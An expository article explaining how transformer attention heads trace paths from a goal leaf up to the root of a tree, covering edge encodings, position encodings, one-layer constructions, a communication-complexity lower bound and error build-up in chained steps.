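# How transformers trace paths through trees with attention, and what this shows about learned reasoning

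## Trees, chaining and attention: the background

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of vectors. Its central operation is attention, which lets each position in the sequence use information from other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Large language models use a form of transformer that produces its output one item at a time. Researchers can't easily see how a model trained on a large share of the internet carries out several steps of reasoning, each depending on the one before. They therefore also study small transformers on artificial tasks, where they control every input and know every correct answer.

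One of these tasks is finding a path through a tree. The network receives a list of the tree's connections, the top node and a node to reach, and must output the nodes on the path between them in order. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a network on this task and analyzed how it finds the path. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that even a very small transformer can learn the task if it can write out intermediate steps. Both networks work backward from the goal, because each node in a tree has at most one parent but can have several children.

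### A tree with seven nodes

A tree consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes, with exactly one path between any two nodes. In a rooted tree, one node, the root, is at the top, and each edge runs down from a parent to its child. Every node except the root has exactly one parent. A node can have any number of children, and a node with none is a leaf. In the path-finding task, the goal node is always a leaf.

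In an example tree, the root is node 1, which has children 2 and 3. Node 2 has children 4 and 5, node 3 has children 6 and 7, and the goal is node 5.

```
         1
       /   \
      2     3
     / \   / \
    4   5 6   7
```

The network receives this tree as a list of six edges in random order, each written with the parent first, for instance (3,7), (1,2), (2,5), (1,3), (3,6), (2,4). The input also specifies that 1 is the root and 5 is the goal.

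Yang and colleagues write $p(i)$ for the parent of node $i$ and $p^2(i)$ for the parent of its parent. In the example, $p(5) = 2$ and $p^2(5) = p(2) = 1$, so the path from goal to root is 5 → 2 → 1. Following this path requires no choices, because the only edge with 5 as its child has 2 as its parent, and the only edge with 2 as its child has 1 as its parent.

Going down, by contrast, requires choices. Two edges leave node 1, and neither leads directly to the goal, so the right choice depends on what lies further below. Node 2 also has two edges, but the choice there only requires comparing its children with the goal, because one of them is 5. The first decision is the hardest, and it gets harder as the tree grows. In a binary tree with $m$ levels below the root, climbing takes $m$ steps and always succeeds, while someone who goes down by picking a child at random each time reaches the goal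 with probability $1/2^m$, which is one in four here and about one in a thousand with ten levels.

A real experiment has to avoid the example's tidy numbering, because halving a node's number and rounding down gives its parent (5 becomes 2, and 2 becomes 1). A network trained only on trees numbered this way could find every path by arithmetic and ignore the edges. Yang and colleagues draw the node labels at random from a larger set, so 5 may sit below 2 in one tree and above it in the next. They also list the edges in random order. Brinkmann and colleagues shuffle theirs for a similar reason, to keep the network from learning simple shortcuts.

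### Backward and forward chaining

Working back from a goal is an old idea in symbolic AI, the branch of the field that stores knowledge as explicit statements and derives new ones by fixed rules. *Propositional Definite Clauses*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's 2023 textbook on AI, describes the method for a simple kind of rule, with a body that lists conditions and a head that holds the conclusion. A fact is a conclusion with no conditions. Three rules are enough to show how it works. They come, slightly shortened, from an example in Saparov and colleagues (2024), *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*:

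- If Alice is a mammal, Alice has fur.
- If Alice is a mammal, Alice is warm-blooded.
- If Alice is warm-blooded, Alice can shiver.

The one fact is that Alice is a mammal, and the question is whether Alice can shiver.

Forward chaining starts from the fact and applies every rule whose conditions hold. The first two rules show that Alice has fur and is warm-blooded, and the third then shows that she can shiver. Backward chaining starts from the question. The only rule that concludes "Alice can shiver" requires that Alice be warm-blooded, and the only rule for that requires that she be a mammal, which is the fact. This search never reaches the rule about fur. The textbook describes the general trade-off this way. Forward chaining, run to the end, derives everything that follows from the facts, while backward chaining deals only with statements that bear on the question.

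Rules of this kind translate directly into a tree.

| In the rules | In a tree | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Node | 1 to 7 |
| Fact | Root | 1 |
| Rule with one condition | Edge from parent to child | "If 1, then 2" |
| Statement to prove | Goal node | 5 |
| Proof | Path from root to goal | 1 → 2 → 5 |

Forward chaining on the example tree starts with 1, derives 2 and 3, and may derive 4, 6 and 7 before 5. It can't choose the wrong branch, because it keeps them all. But the derived statements show only that 5 follows from 1. To find the path, a program must also record which rule produced each statement and trace that record back from 5. Backward chaining visits only 5, 2 and 1.

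Not every set of rules translates into a tree. A rule with two conditions joined by "and" does not correspond to a single edge, because both conditions must hold for the conclusion to follow. Even rules with one condition each may not form a tree. The original Alice example also includes the rule that Alice is warm-blooded if she is a bird, which gives "Alice is warm-blooded" two parents. Backward chaining then has to choose between them. If it picks the bird rule, it gets stuck, because no fact or rule establishes that Alice is a bird, and it has to try the other rule. The textbook's procedure always includes this step of choosing a rule, but in a tree the step has only one option.

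The word "forward" has a second meaning in the recent theory. Yang and colleagues define a "backward reasoning" task, which is to output the path from goal to root, and a "forward reasoning" task, which is to output that same path and then reverse it. On the example tree, the forward reasoning task produces 5, 2, 1 and then 2, 5. They also call the second half "forward chaining", but it is not forward chaining in the older sense. Nodes 3, 4, 6 and 7 play no part in it, and there is no need to choose between children at node 1 because the path is already in the record. The closest parallel in symbolic AI is the textbook's remark that the rules from a finished backward proof can be used to derive the conclusion again, starting from the facts. A proof that a transformer learns the forward reasoning task therefore covers backward chaining and reversal, but leaves open whether a transformer learns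 to search downwards from the root.

### One attention head

In a transformer, each position in the sequence has a vector $x_i$, a list of numbers that represents what the position holds, such as a node or an edge. An attention head is a unit that moves information between positions. It multiplies each $x_i$ by three matrices of learned weights to produce three new vectors, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. A position's query and the other positions' keys determine where it gets information from, and their values determine what information it gets.

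The head first compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$. The attention score is their dot product, divided by the square root of the key's length $d_k$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

The output at position $i$ is the average of all the values under these weights, $\sum_j w_{ij} v_j$. Vaswani and colleagues stack the queries, keys and values as the rows of three matrices and write the whole operation in one line:

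$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is meant to help training. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where small changes to the weights have almost no effect, so learning stalls. Yang and colleagues leave the factor out, which doesn't change what a head can compute, because the learned weights can absorb it. They also write vectors as columns and merge the query and key matrices into one matrix $W^{KQ}$, so the score becomes $x_j^\top W^{KQ} x_i$.

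A weighted average can be very close to a copy of one of its inputs. Suppose that six positions hold the six edges of the example tree, and that a head gives one edge the score $s$ and the other five the score 0. The weight on the first edge is $e^s/(e^s+5)$. At $s = 0$ this is one sixth, and the head returns a plain average. At $s = 2$ the weight is about 0.60, at $s = 5$ about 0.97, and at $s = 10$ about 0.9998, where the output is almost exactly the value of that edge. The weight never reaches 1, so theorems about such heads are usually stated in the limit as the scores grow.

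Since keys and values come from different matrices, a head can match on one part of a vector and copy another. If the keys carry the child of each edge and the values carry the parent, a query for node 5 matches the edge (2,5), and the head moves one edge up the tree by outputting a vector close to the one for node 2.

One look-up is enough to move up from a node with one parent, but moving down is harder when a node has several children. If the keys encode the parent, the values encode the child, and the query is for node 1, then the edges (1,2) and (1,3) match equally well. Softmax gives each about half the weight, so the output is about $\tfrac{1}{2}v_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}v_3$. This mixture still holds information about both children, and further computation could separate them, but it does not identify which node comes next.

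### Heads, layers and output

A transformer layer usually has several heads working in parallel, each with its own matrices, so one position can collect different kinds of information at once. The original model of Vaswani and colleagues has eight heads per layer. Another matrix combines the heads' outputs. After the attention step, a small feed-forward network, often called an MLP, processes each position separately and moves no information between positions.

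Both parts add their results to the vector that is already there. Brinkmann and colleagues write this, leaving out a rescaling step that many transformers include, as

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $\ell$ is the number of the layer, $a_i^\ell$ the output of its attention heads at position $i$, and $m_i^\ell$ the output of its MLP. The running sum is known as the residual stream. It matters for multi-step reasoning because a result that one layer adds to the stream is available to the layers after it.

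A language model processes text in units called tokens. To produce output, it converts the final vector at the last position into a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer input, which is called autoregressive output. A mask keeps each position from using information from later ones, so each prediction depends only on the tokens up to that point.

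The model in Yang and colleagues' theorems is simpler than this. It has a single attention layer, with no MLP or residual stream, and it appends its whole output vector to the input instead of picking a token. Any intermediate result it reuses has to pass through this growing sequence.

### Written steps and steps across layers

Climbing from node 5 to node 1 takes two look-ups, and the second cannot begin until the first has returned node 2. Adding more heads to the same layer does not help, because they all read the same vectors and none can use another's output. A transformer can do the second look-up in one of two places.

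A transformer can take the second step up the tree in a later layer. One layer finds the parent of node 5, which is node 2, and adds it to the residual stream. The next layer uses that result as its query and finds node 2's parent, node 1. The six-layer network of Brinkmann and colleagues climbs this way, in a single pass before any output appears. Because the number of layers is fixed before training, a network that climbs one edge per layer runs out of layers on a long enough path. The intermediate nodes exist only as patterns of numbers inside the network, so researchers need special methods to detect them.

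The network can also write down the intermediate result. It outputs node 2, which becomes part of the input, and a second pass through the same weights looks up node 2's parent. This is the simplest form of chain of thought, and the one-layer constructions of Yang and colleagues depend on it. The path can then have more steps than the network has layers, but each step takes a full pass.

Saparov and colleagues point out that a model that writes out its steps towards a goal may still have to search inside a single pass to avoid a wrong turn. Whether it does depends largely on the order of the steps. On the example tree, a network that must start at the root and write 1 → 2 → 5 has to choose 2 over 3 before it has written anything that could help, so it must look ahead using its layers. If it can write 5 → 2 → 1 first, it needs only one look-up for each node it writes.

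## How the model tells parent from child: role and position encodings

The look-up from node 5 to node 2 works only if the input shows that 2 is the parent, that 5 is the child and that both belong to the same edge. A plain list of node tokens doesn't give an attention head this information. The head's output is a weighted sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so for a position that attends to every token, shuffling the tokens doesn't change the output unless their vectors contain information about order.

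Suppose the network receives the six edges of the example tree as twelve separate node tokens. Exchanging nodes 5 and 6 gives a second tree:

```
       Tree A                Tree B

         1                     1
       /   \                 /   \
      2     3               2     3
     / \   / \             / \   / \
    4   5 6   7           4   6 5   7
```

Both trees produce the same twelve tokens: 1 twice, 2 and 3 three times each, and 4, 5, 6 and 7 once each. Without information about order, the network must give the same answer for goal 5 in both, although the path is 5 → 2 → 1 in tree A and 5 → 3 → 1 in tree B. Neither training nor extra layers can fix this. The causal masks in language models make positions differ, because earlier positions have fewer tokens to attend to. But they don't help a one-layer network, because its answer comes from the last position, which can attend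 to every token.

The tokens alone don't specify which two form an edge or which of those two is the parent. Researchers supply this information in several ways, which differ in how much they leave for the network to work out.

### Roles in the input itself

Yang and colleagues supply both facts. They give each edge a single vector, an edge column, with the parent's vector in the upper slot and the child's in the lower one. If $a_i$ is the vector for node $i$, the edge (2,5) becomes $a_2$ stacked on $a_5$, and the whole input for tree A is

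$$E = \begin{pmatrix} a_3 & a_1 & a_2 & a_1 & a_3 & a_2 & 0 & a_5 \\ a_7 & a_2 & a_5 & a_3 & a_6 & a_4 & a_1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last two columns hold the root and the goal, with zeros in the unused slots. The edges can come in any order, and only the goal has to be last, because the network's output comes from the last column.

In their construction, which sets the weights explicitly, the attention score compares the lower slot of each edge with the upper slot of the last column, which is why the goal is in an upper slot. The value is the whole column. Each node has the same vector in every edge, so whatever the head learns about matching node 5 applies to any edge with 5 as its child.

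*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) makes every possible edge a separate vocabulary item. The network receives two separate chains of nodes and a starting node, and must output the last node of the chain that contains the starting node. Each item is represented by a one-hot vector, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the vectors for edges (2,5) and (5,2) are as different as those for any other two items.

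The drawback is that the vectors no longer show that (2,5) and (2,4) share a node, so the weights have to store that information separately for each edge. In the one-layer construction of Ran-Milo and colleagues, the attention matrix gives node $u$ a high score with every edge $(u,v)$, and the value matrix maps each $(u,v)$ to $v$. To climb a tree instead, the weights would link 5 to (2,5), and (2,5) to 2. Seven nodes form 49 ordered pairs, so the vocabulary has 56 items and the attention matrix has 3,136 entries. If an edge never appears in training, the entries for reading it stay at their starting values. A head that works on edge columns can still handle an unfamiliar edge between familiar nodes.

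Brinkmann and colleagues keep the two ends of an edge as separate tokens but give every node two versions, one for when it is a source and one for when it is a target. The edge (2,5) becomes "2" followed by "→5". The arrow shows the edge's direction and also identifies the root and the leaves, because in the edge list the root never has an arrow and a leaf always does. But the tokens alone don't show which source belongs to which target. Trees A and B still produce the same tokens, with 1, 2 and 3 appearing twice each without an arrow and 2 to 7 once each with one. The network has to pair sources with targets by their order, and probes of the trained network confirm that its first layer does this by copying each source onto the position of its target.

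Some networks receive neither fact in the tokens and have to work out both from position. The inputs compare as follows.

| Work | Input for the edge (2,5) | Pairing | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | One vector with slots for 2 and 5 | Given | Given |
| Ran-Milo and colleagues | One item for the ordered pair | Given | Given |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | "2", then "→5" | From order | Given |
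| Networks with position encodings only | "2", then "5", then an end marker | From order | From order |

### Attending a fixed distance back

A position encoding is a vector that depends only on a token's place in the sequence. In the sinusoidal version, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced with the original transformer, each pair of entries is the cosine and sine of an angle that grows with the position, like the hand of a clock. Different pairs turn at different speeds. Moving $\ell$ places along the sequence turns every hand by a fixed amount, so a single matrix $R^{(\ell)}$ converts the encoding of any position into the one $\ell$ places later:

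$$p_{i+\ell} = R^{(\ell)} p_i$$

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, use this property to build an "attention chooser". This is a head designed for one kind of token, $x$, and one distance, $\ell$. At a token of kind $x$ it attends to the token $\ell$ places back, and at any other token it attends to the start of the sequence. Its score is

$$s_{ij} = \eta\left(p_i \cdot p_{j+\ell} + \xi\, c_i\, (p_1 \cdot p_j)\right)$$

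where $\eta$ and $\xi$ are large constants, and $c_i$ is 0 if token $i$ is of kind $x$ and at least 1 otherwise. The dot product of two position encodings is largest when the positions are the same. At a token of kind $x$, only the first term remains, and it peaks at $j = i - \ell$. Everywhere else the second term dominates and peaks at $j = 1$. That position holds a start marker, and the value matrix deletes its content, so the head adds almost nothing.

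In this input, an end marker follows the two nodes of each edge. At the end marker, one chooser copies the source node from two places back, and another copies the target node from one place back. Each writes to a separate part of the marker's vector, called a buffer. For the edge (2,5), a vector that held only "end marker" now holds "end marker, 2, 5". Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so small amounts of other tokens are copied too, and the MLP removes them by setting every entry below a threshold to zero.

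Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer network from scratch on graph questions that take three or four steps. In the one example of first-layer attention they publish, each edge's end marker puts nearly all its weight on that edge's source and target. The training objective scored only the predicted nodes and answers, so the network learned this copying step without direct supervision.

### Copying node 2 next to node 5

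*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) gives a simpler construction that copies from the previous token. It uses the same three tokens per edge. Each token's vector has four blocks, each with one entry per node, followed by a constant and a position encoding. Both nodes of an edge start in the fourth block, so at first only position distinguishes the parent from the child.

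With the edges of tree A in the order above, the edge (2,5) occupies positions 8, 9 and 10: node 2, node 5 and the end marker. The position encoding is a single clock hand, $p_i = (\cos i\alpha, \sin i\alpha)$, and the query turns it back by one place. The score is then

$$s_{ij} = \beta \cos\big((j - i + 1)\alpha\big)$$

which is largest at $j = i - 1$. For node 5 at position 9, the highest score goes to position 8, and positions 7 and 9 tie for second place.

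Suppose that $\beta$ is large enough to give position 8 a weight of 0.96 and its two neighbors 0.02 each, with practically nothing left for the rest. Position 7 is the end marker of the previous edge, and its blocks are all zero. The weighted average of the fourth blocks is therefore

$$0.96\,(0,1,0,0,0,0,0) + 0.02\,(0,0,0,0,1,0,0) = (0,\,0.96,\,0,\,0,\,0.02,\,0,\,0)$$

The layer doubles this vector, subtracts 1 from every entry and applies ReLU, which replaces negative entries with 0. The result is $(0, 0.92, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, which keeps an entry for node 2 but no trace of node 5. The layer adds this result to the third block, which was empty, and leaves the fourth block unchanged.

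| Position | Token | Third and fourth blocks before | Third and fourth blocks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Node 2 | empty, 2 | empty, 2 |
| 9 | Node 5 | empty, 5 | 0.92 × 2, 5 |
| 10 | End marker | empty, empty | 0.92 × 5, empty |

The vector at position 9 now has the parent in one block and the child in another. Apart from the factor 0.92, it is an edge column. Each source copies from the end marker before it, which is empty. Without the markers, node 2 at position 8 would copy the child of the previous edge, and its vector would look like an edge that isn't in the tree.

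The step tolerates some imprecision. Ma and Sojoudi prove that if the share of attention that goes to the wrong positions is at most $\delta$, for any $\delta$ below one eighth, the copied node's entry is scaled by a factor of at least $1 - 2\delta$ and every other entry is exactly zero. But keeping the error that small requires large weights. The position encoding must not repeat within the longest possible sequence, so neighboring positions have almost the same encoding, and $\beta$ has to grow roughly with the square of the maximum length. In their formulas, a limit of 34 tokens is enough for tree A, and the weights in the example then require $\beta$ to be about 14,500. Covering every graph on seven nodes requires a limit of 163 tokens and a $\beta$ of about 333,000.

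Ma and Sojoudi set this layer by hand and keep it fixed while they train the next one, so their theorem about learning doesn't show that training discovers the copying step. The evidence that it does comes from the networks trained by Zhu and colleagues and by Brinkmann and colleagues. The hand-set layer also copies the previous node onto each node that the model writes. This gives the model a record of its moves for depth-first search, which follows one branch at a time and backs up at dead ends.

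### How large a single layer would have to be

Copying takes one layer and the look-up takes another. A single layer could in principle do both at once, but Ma and Sojoudi prove that on graphs with many edges it would have to be very large. In their test task, the network receives $M$ edges, with source and target as separate tokens, and then a node with exactly one outgoing edge. It has to name the target of that edge. Any one-layer transformer that always gets this right satisfies

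$$H \cdot d \cdot p = \Omega(M)$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the width of the vectors and $p$ the number of bits in each entry. The symbol $\Omega(M)$ means that the product grows at least in proportion to $M$. A dense graph on $N$ nodes has on the order of $N^2$ edges, so the product must grow like $N^2$ as well. Their own two-layer network, which carries out a whole depth-first search, needs only about $N \log N$.

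A head computes the weight for a target token from that token, its position and the query, so the token just before it has no influence on the weight. When the head weights node 5, it can't use the fact that the 5 follows a 2, so it can't single out the right target. It has to retrieve some summary of all $M$ targets, which is more information than a layer can deliver if it can send only a few bits to the last position.

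The proof turns this into a game called INDEX. Alice has a list of $M$ bits, and Bob has a number between 1 and $M$. Alice sends Bob one message, and he must then name the bit at that position in her list. She doesn't know which bit he needs, so a message that always works must contain on the order of $M$ bits.

Ma and Sojoudi show that a small one-layer network would give the players a shorter message. Alice's bits decide the targets of the edges. Bob's number decides which edge starts at the query node $q$, while the other edges start at ordinary nodes. Suppose that Alice has the bits 1, 0, 0, 1 and Bob has the number 3:

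| Edge | Source, set by Bob | Target, set by Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a_1$ | $b_{1,1}$ |
| 2 | $a_1$ | $b_{2,0}$ |
| 3 | $q$ | $b_{1,0}$ |
| 4 | $a_2$ | $b_{2,1}$ |

The second subscript of each target is Alice's bit. A correct network outputs $b_{1,0}$, so Bob learns that the third bit is 0. The nodes form a grid, so $M$ edges need only about $3\sqrt{M}$ nodes, and the number of edges can grow like $N^2$.

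The players can run the network together. The last token is always $q$, in the same place, so Alice can compute the weight and value of every target token without knowing Bob's number. For each head, she sends Bob the sum of her weighted values, which is $d$ numbers of about $p$ bits, and the sum of her weights. Bob adds the terms for all the other tokens, divides by the total weight and finishes the computation. Alice sends on the order of $H \cdot d \cdot p$ bits in total, which cannot be much less than $M$ without violating the known limit for INDEX. Swapping sources and targets throughout the argument gives the same bound for finding a parent.

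Ma and Sojoudi give Lean 4 proofs, which a computer can check, for all their theoretical results. The bound concerns how much information attention can carry to one position. It doesn't show that two layers need fewer parameters or less time, since the weight matrices in their two-layer network also have on the order of $N^2$ entries.

This is consistent with the one-layer constructions of Yang and colleagues and Ran-Milo and colleagues, because their inputs arrive with the two ends of each edge already joined in one column. The attention weight on that column depends on one end of the edge and the value includes the other, so the head can pick out the right edge directly. The proof also fails for such an input, because Alice and Bob would each control half of every vector, and Alice could no longer compute her share of the sum alone. Reports that one layer is enough to climb a tree leave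 out the layer that would build the edges from separate tokens.

For trees, though, the bound is much weaker than $N^2$. A tree on $N$ nodes has only $N - 1$ edges, and for that many edges the theorem requires a product of order $N$. A network with one-hot node vectors is already that wide. The proof also uses graphs that aren't trees, since several edges can lead to the same node. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether one layer of moderate width could find parents in a tree from separate tokens.

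### An input without position encodings

*Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das, 2026) presents constructions without position encodings for depth-first search and other graph algorithms. The input has one vector per node instead of one per edge. For a graph on $n$ nodes, each vector has $6n + 3$ entries, which include the node's one-hot identity, its row of the adjacency matrix, an empty slot for its parent, a record of visited nodes and some flags. The adjacency row has a 1 for every node that an edge from this node leads to. In tree A, where edges run from parent to child, the row for node 2 is $(0,0,0,1,1,0,0)$, which marks nodes 4 and 5 as its children.

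This input shows which nodes are connected and which is the parent, and it lists all of a node's children in one place. A deeper construction by Ma and Sojoudi, which also starts from separate tokens, needs two layers to assemble the same information, one to bind the edges and another to collect the children. The network of Dutta and colleagues fills the parent slot only when the search moves down from a node to its child, by writing the parent into the vector for the new step. It can therefore go back up only along edges that it has already followed down. A head that used the adjacency rows as keys could move up an edge without having followed it down. In tree A, for example, it could find the parent of node 5 because only node 2 has a 1 in the fifth place of its row.

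Order still matters in these constructions. They use hard attention instead of softmax, which means they select the position with the highest score and, if there is a tie, the earliest one. At node 2, the unvisited children 4 and 5 score equally, so the order of the input vectors decides which branch the network explores first. When the network also has to compute the Strahler number, a measure of how heavily a tree branches, it needs the most recent record of the parent, not the earliest. Dutta and colleagues therefore add a step number to each generated vector so that later records score higher.

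They also consider trees written as strings of "up" and "down" steps, which trace a walk around the tree. The network that rebuilds a tree from such a string receives a vector for each step, which includes a one-hot block giving the step's place in the string. This block serves as a position encoding, although the formal definition counts it as part of the token. The network couldn't work without it, since every seven-node tree gives six ups and six downs, and only their order differs between trees.

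## Climbing from the goal to the root, one written step at a time

When each edge is given as a single column, one attention head can climb a tree of any shape. Theorem 1 of Yang and colleagues gives weights for a one-layer network that does this. Its value and output matrices are identity matrices, which pass the columns through unchanged, so the only matrix left to choose is $B$, which determines the attention scores.

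### The weights

The input is the matrix $E$ from the previous section, which has $N+1$ columns for a tree with $N$ nodes: the edges, the root and the goal. Write $y_j$ for the lower slot of column $j$, and $x$ for the upper slot of the last column, which holds the current node, at first the goal. The combined query and key matrix has $B$ in its lower left block and zeros everywhere else, so the score of column $j$ is

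$$s_j = y_j^\top B x$$

Let $A$ be the matrix whose columns are the vectors of all $S$ possible nodes. Yang and colleagues choose $B$ so that

$$A^\top B A = \alpha I$$

The product $a_i^\top B a_j$ equals $\alpha$ if $i$ and $j$ are the same node and 0 otherwise. With one-hot vectors, $B$ is $\alpha I$. The output is the softmax-weighted average of the columns, and it becomes the new last column. If this column is the edge from the current node to its parent, its upper slot holds the parent, which becomes the current node for the next step.

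On the example tree, with goal 5, the scores for the two steps are as follows.

| Column | Upper slot | Lower slot | Step 1, current node 5 | Step 2, current node 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge (3,7) | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge (1,2) | 1 | 2 | 0 | $\alpha$ |
| Edge (2,5) | 2 | 5 | $\alpha$ | 0 |
| Edge (1,3) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge (3,6) | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge (2,4) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Root | empty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
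| Goal | 5 | empty | 0 | 0 |
| First output | 2 | 5 | not yet there | 0 |

The two outputs are the edges (2,5) and (1,2), and their upper slots give the rest of the path, 2 and 1.

By the theorem, for any tree with distinct nodes, the outputs approach the correct edges as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. The proof follows the path up one step at a time. The current node always appears exactly once among the lower slots, so one column has score $\alpha$ and the others have 0. As $\alpha$ grows, softmax moves all the weight to that column. The columns the network has added don't interfere, because their lower slots hold only nodes the climb has already left. The goal column doesn't match itself, because its lower slot is empty.

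### Feeding a blend back in

For any finite $\alpha$, the output is a blend. The first step has eight columns, so the edge (2,5) gets a weight of $e^\alpha/(e^\alpha+7)$, which is about 0.955 at $\alpha = 5$ and 0.9997 at $\alpha = 10$. In general, step $k$ has $N+k$ columns. If all the earlier outputs were exactly right, the correct column would get

$$w_k = \frac{e^\alpha}{e^\alpha + N + k - 1}$$

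At $\alpha = 5$, each of the seven wrong columns gets 0.0064 in the first step. The upper slot of the output is then approximately

$$0.961\,a_2 + 0.013\,a_1 + 0.013\,a_3 + 0.006\,a_5$$

Node 2's share is slightly larger than 0.955 because node 2 is also the parent in the edge (2,4). The network appends its whole output instead of picking a token, so this blend becomes the next query.

The edge (1,2) therefore scores $5 \times 0.961 = 4.81$ in the second step instead of 5. Several wrong columns now score slightly above 0, because the query contains small amounts of nodes 1, 3 and 5. Together these effects lower the weight on (1,2) from 0.949 to 0.937. With a smaller $\alpha$, the weight drops much more.

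| $\alpha$ | Weight on (2,5), step 1 | Weight on (1,2), step 2, after a clean first output | Weight on (1,2), step 2, after the blended output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.742 | 0.715 | 0.540 |
| 5 | 0.955 | 0.949 | 0.937 |
| 10 | 0.9997 | 0.9996 | 0.9996 |

The clean outputs correspond to training, when Yang and colleagues supply the correct earlier steps (teacher forcing). At test time, the network has only its own blended outputs.

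Longer climbs in larger trees make the feedback worse. A weaker output lowers the next score, which weakens the next output further. In a 31-node binary tree with four levels below the root, $\alpha = 5$ gives the correct edge a weight of about 0.83 in the first step, then 0.66, 0.45 and 0.22. With clean outputs, the fourth weight would still be 0.81. At $\alpha = 10$, all four weights stay above 0.998.

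Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough $\alpha$ always prevents this decline. If at most a share $\delta$ of any output up to some step came from wrong edges, the difference between the right score and the wrong ones keeps at least a fraction $1 - 3\delta$ of its value, so the loss is at most about $3\delta\alpha$. But $\delta$ falls roughly like $e^{-\alpha}$, so this loss goes to zero as $\alpha$ grows. For a sufficiently trained network, the error at every step of a new tree is at most twice the error bound for the training trees, with a further factor if the new tree is larger, and this bound does not compound from one step to the next.

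*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that when models reason in continuous vectors, the expected squared error grows with the number of steps, and exponentially if each step magnifies small differences. Choosing a token at each step avoids this by discarding errors too small to change the choice. In the 31-node tree, this would be enough to find the right path even at $\alpha = 5$, where the correct edge has only 0.22 of the weight in the fourth step but no other column has more than 0.03. If the network replaced each output with its strongest edge, the weight on the correct edge would never fall below 0.81.

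Networks can also clean up their vectors without writing ordinary text. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that converts its internal state to discrete symbols and back between passes, which lets it run for more passes without accumulating noise. In the network of Zhu and colleagues, the MLP that filters out small entries also gives the remaining nodes equal shares, so one vector can hold several nodes. The single head has no such step, but softmax removes some of the noise when $\alpha$ is large, since a slightly impure query still produces an almost pure output. Recurrent networks with affine updates, which only multiply their state by a matrix and add a vector, can't correct errors between states in this way. According to *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*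 (2026), they lose track of the state once the accumulated error exceeds the margin between states.

### Larger trees need larger scores

The formula for the weight also shows how $\alpha$ must grow with the tree. To give the correct column a share of at least $c$ when there are $n$ wrong ones, a single step with a clean query needs

$$\alpha \geq \ln\left(\frac{nc}{1-c}\right)$$

For the right column to get 99% of the attention, its score must exceed those of the wrong columns by about 6.5 when there are seven of them, 11.5 when there are a thousand and 18.4 when there are a million. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the same logarithmic growth for softmax in general. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores have fixed upper and lower limits, every weight eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

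This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Yang and colleagues take the nodes of their trees from a fixed set of $S$ names. No tree can have more than $S$ nodes, so a single large $\alpha$ works for all of them. It would not work for trees of unlimited size, but the network would need new vectors for the additional nodes anyway.

### When node vectors overlap

The theorem assumes that the node vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The condition $A^\top B A = \alpha I$ amounts to $S^2$ linear equations for the entries of $B$, and independence guarantees that they have a solution. One solution is

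$$B = \alpha A (A^\top A)^{-2} A^\top$$

Independent vectors may still overlap. Take $a_5 = (1, 0)$ and $a_6 = (0.6, 0.8)$, whose dot product is 0.6. With $B = \alpha I$, a query for node 5 would give the edge (3,6) a score of $0.6\alpha$. The matrix

$$B = \alpha \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 2.125 \end{pmatrix}$$

removes the overlap, so each node scores $\alpha$ with itself and 0 with the other. But the closer the two vectors are, the larger the entries of $B$ have to be. If two vectors of length 1 have the dot product $c$, the largest factor by which $B$ stretches a vector is $\alpha/(1-c)$, which is $2.5\alpha$ here and $100\alpha$ at $c = 0.99$.

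If two nodes have the same vector, no choice of $B$ can distinguish them. For example, if $a_5 = a_6$, the edges (2,5) and (3,6) always tie, and the first output is an even blend of the two.

Distinct vectors can fail too. Suppose that $a_7$ is the average of $a_5$ and $a_6$. Scores are linear in the child's vector, so for any query and any $B$, the score for child 7 is the average of the scores for children 5 and 6, and can't be higher than both. If the goal is 7, the edge (3,7) therefore never has the single highest score, however large the weights are.

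$S$ vectors can only be independent if each has at least $S$ entries. The look-up doesn't strictly require independence, because the matching column only has to score higher than the others, which don't all have to score 0. If all node vectors are different and have length 1, $B = \alpha I$ is enough, since each vector has its largest dot product with itself. In the example with nodes 5, 6 and 7, the average's shorter length caused the problem.

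*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, saves space by replacing one-hot vectors with random vectors that are almost at right angles to each other. The number of entries in each vector then grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. The gap between the matching score and the next highest falls from 1 to $1 - 2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest overlap allowed between vectors.

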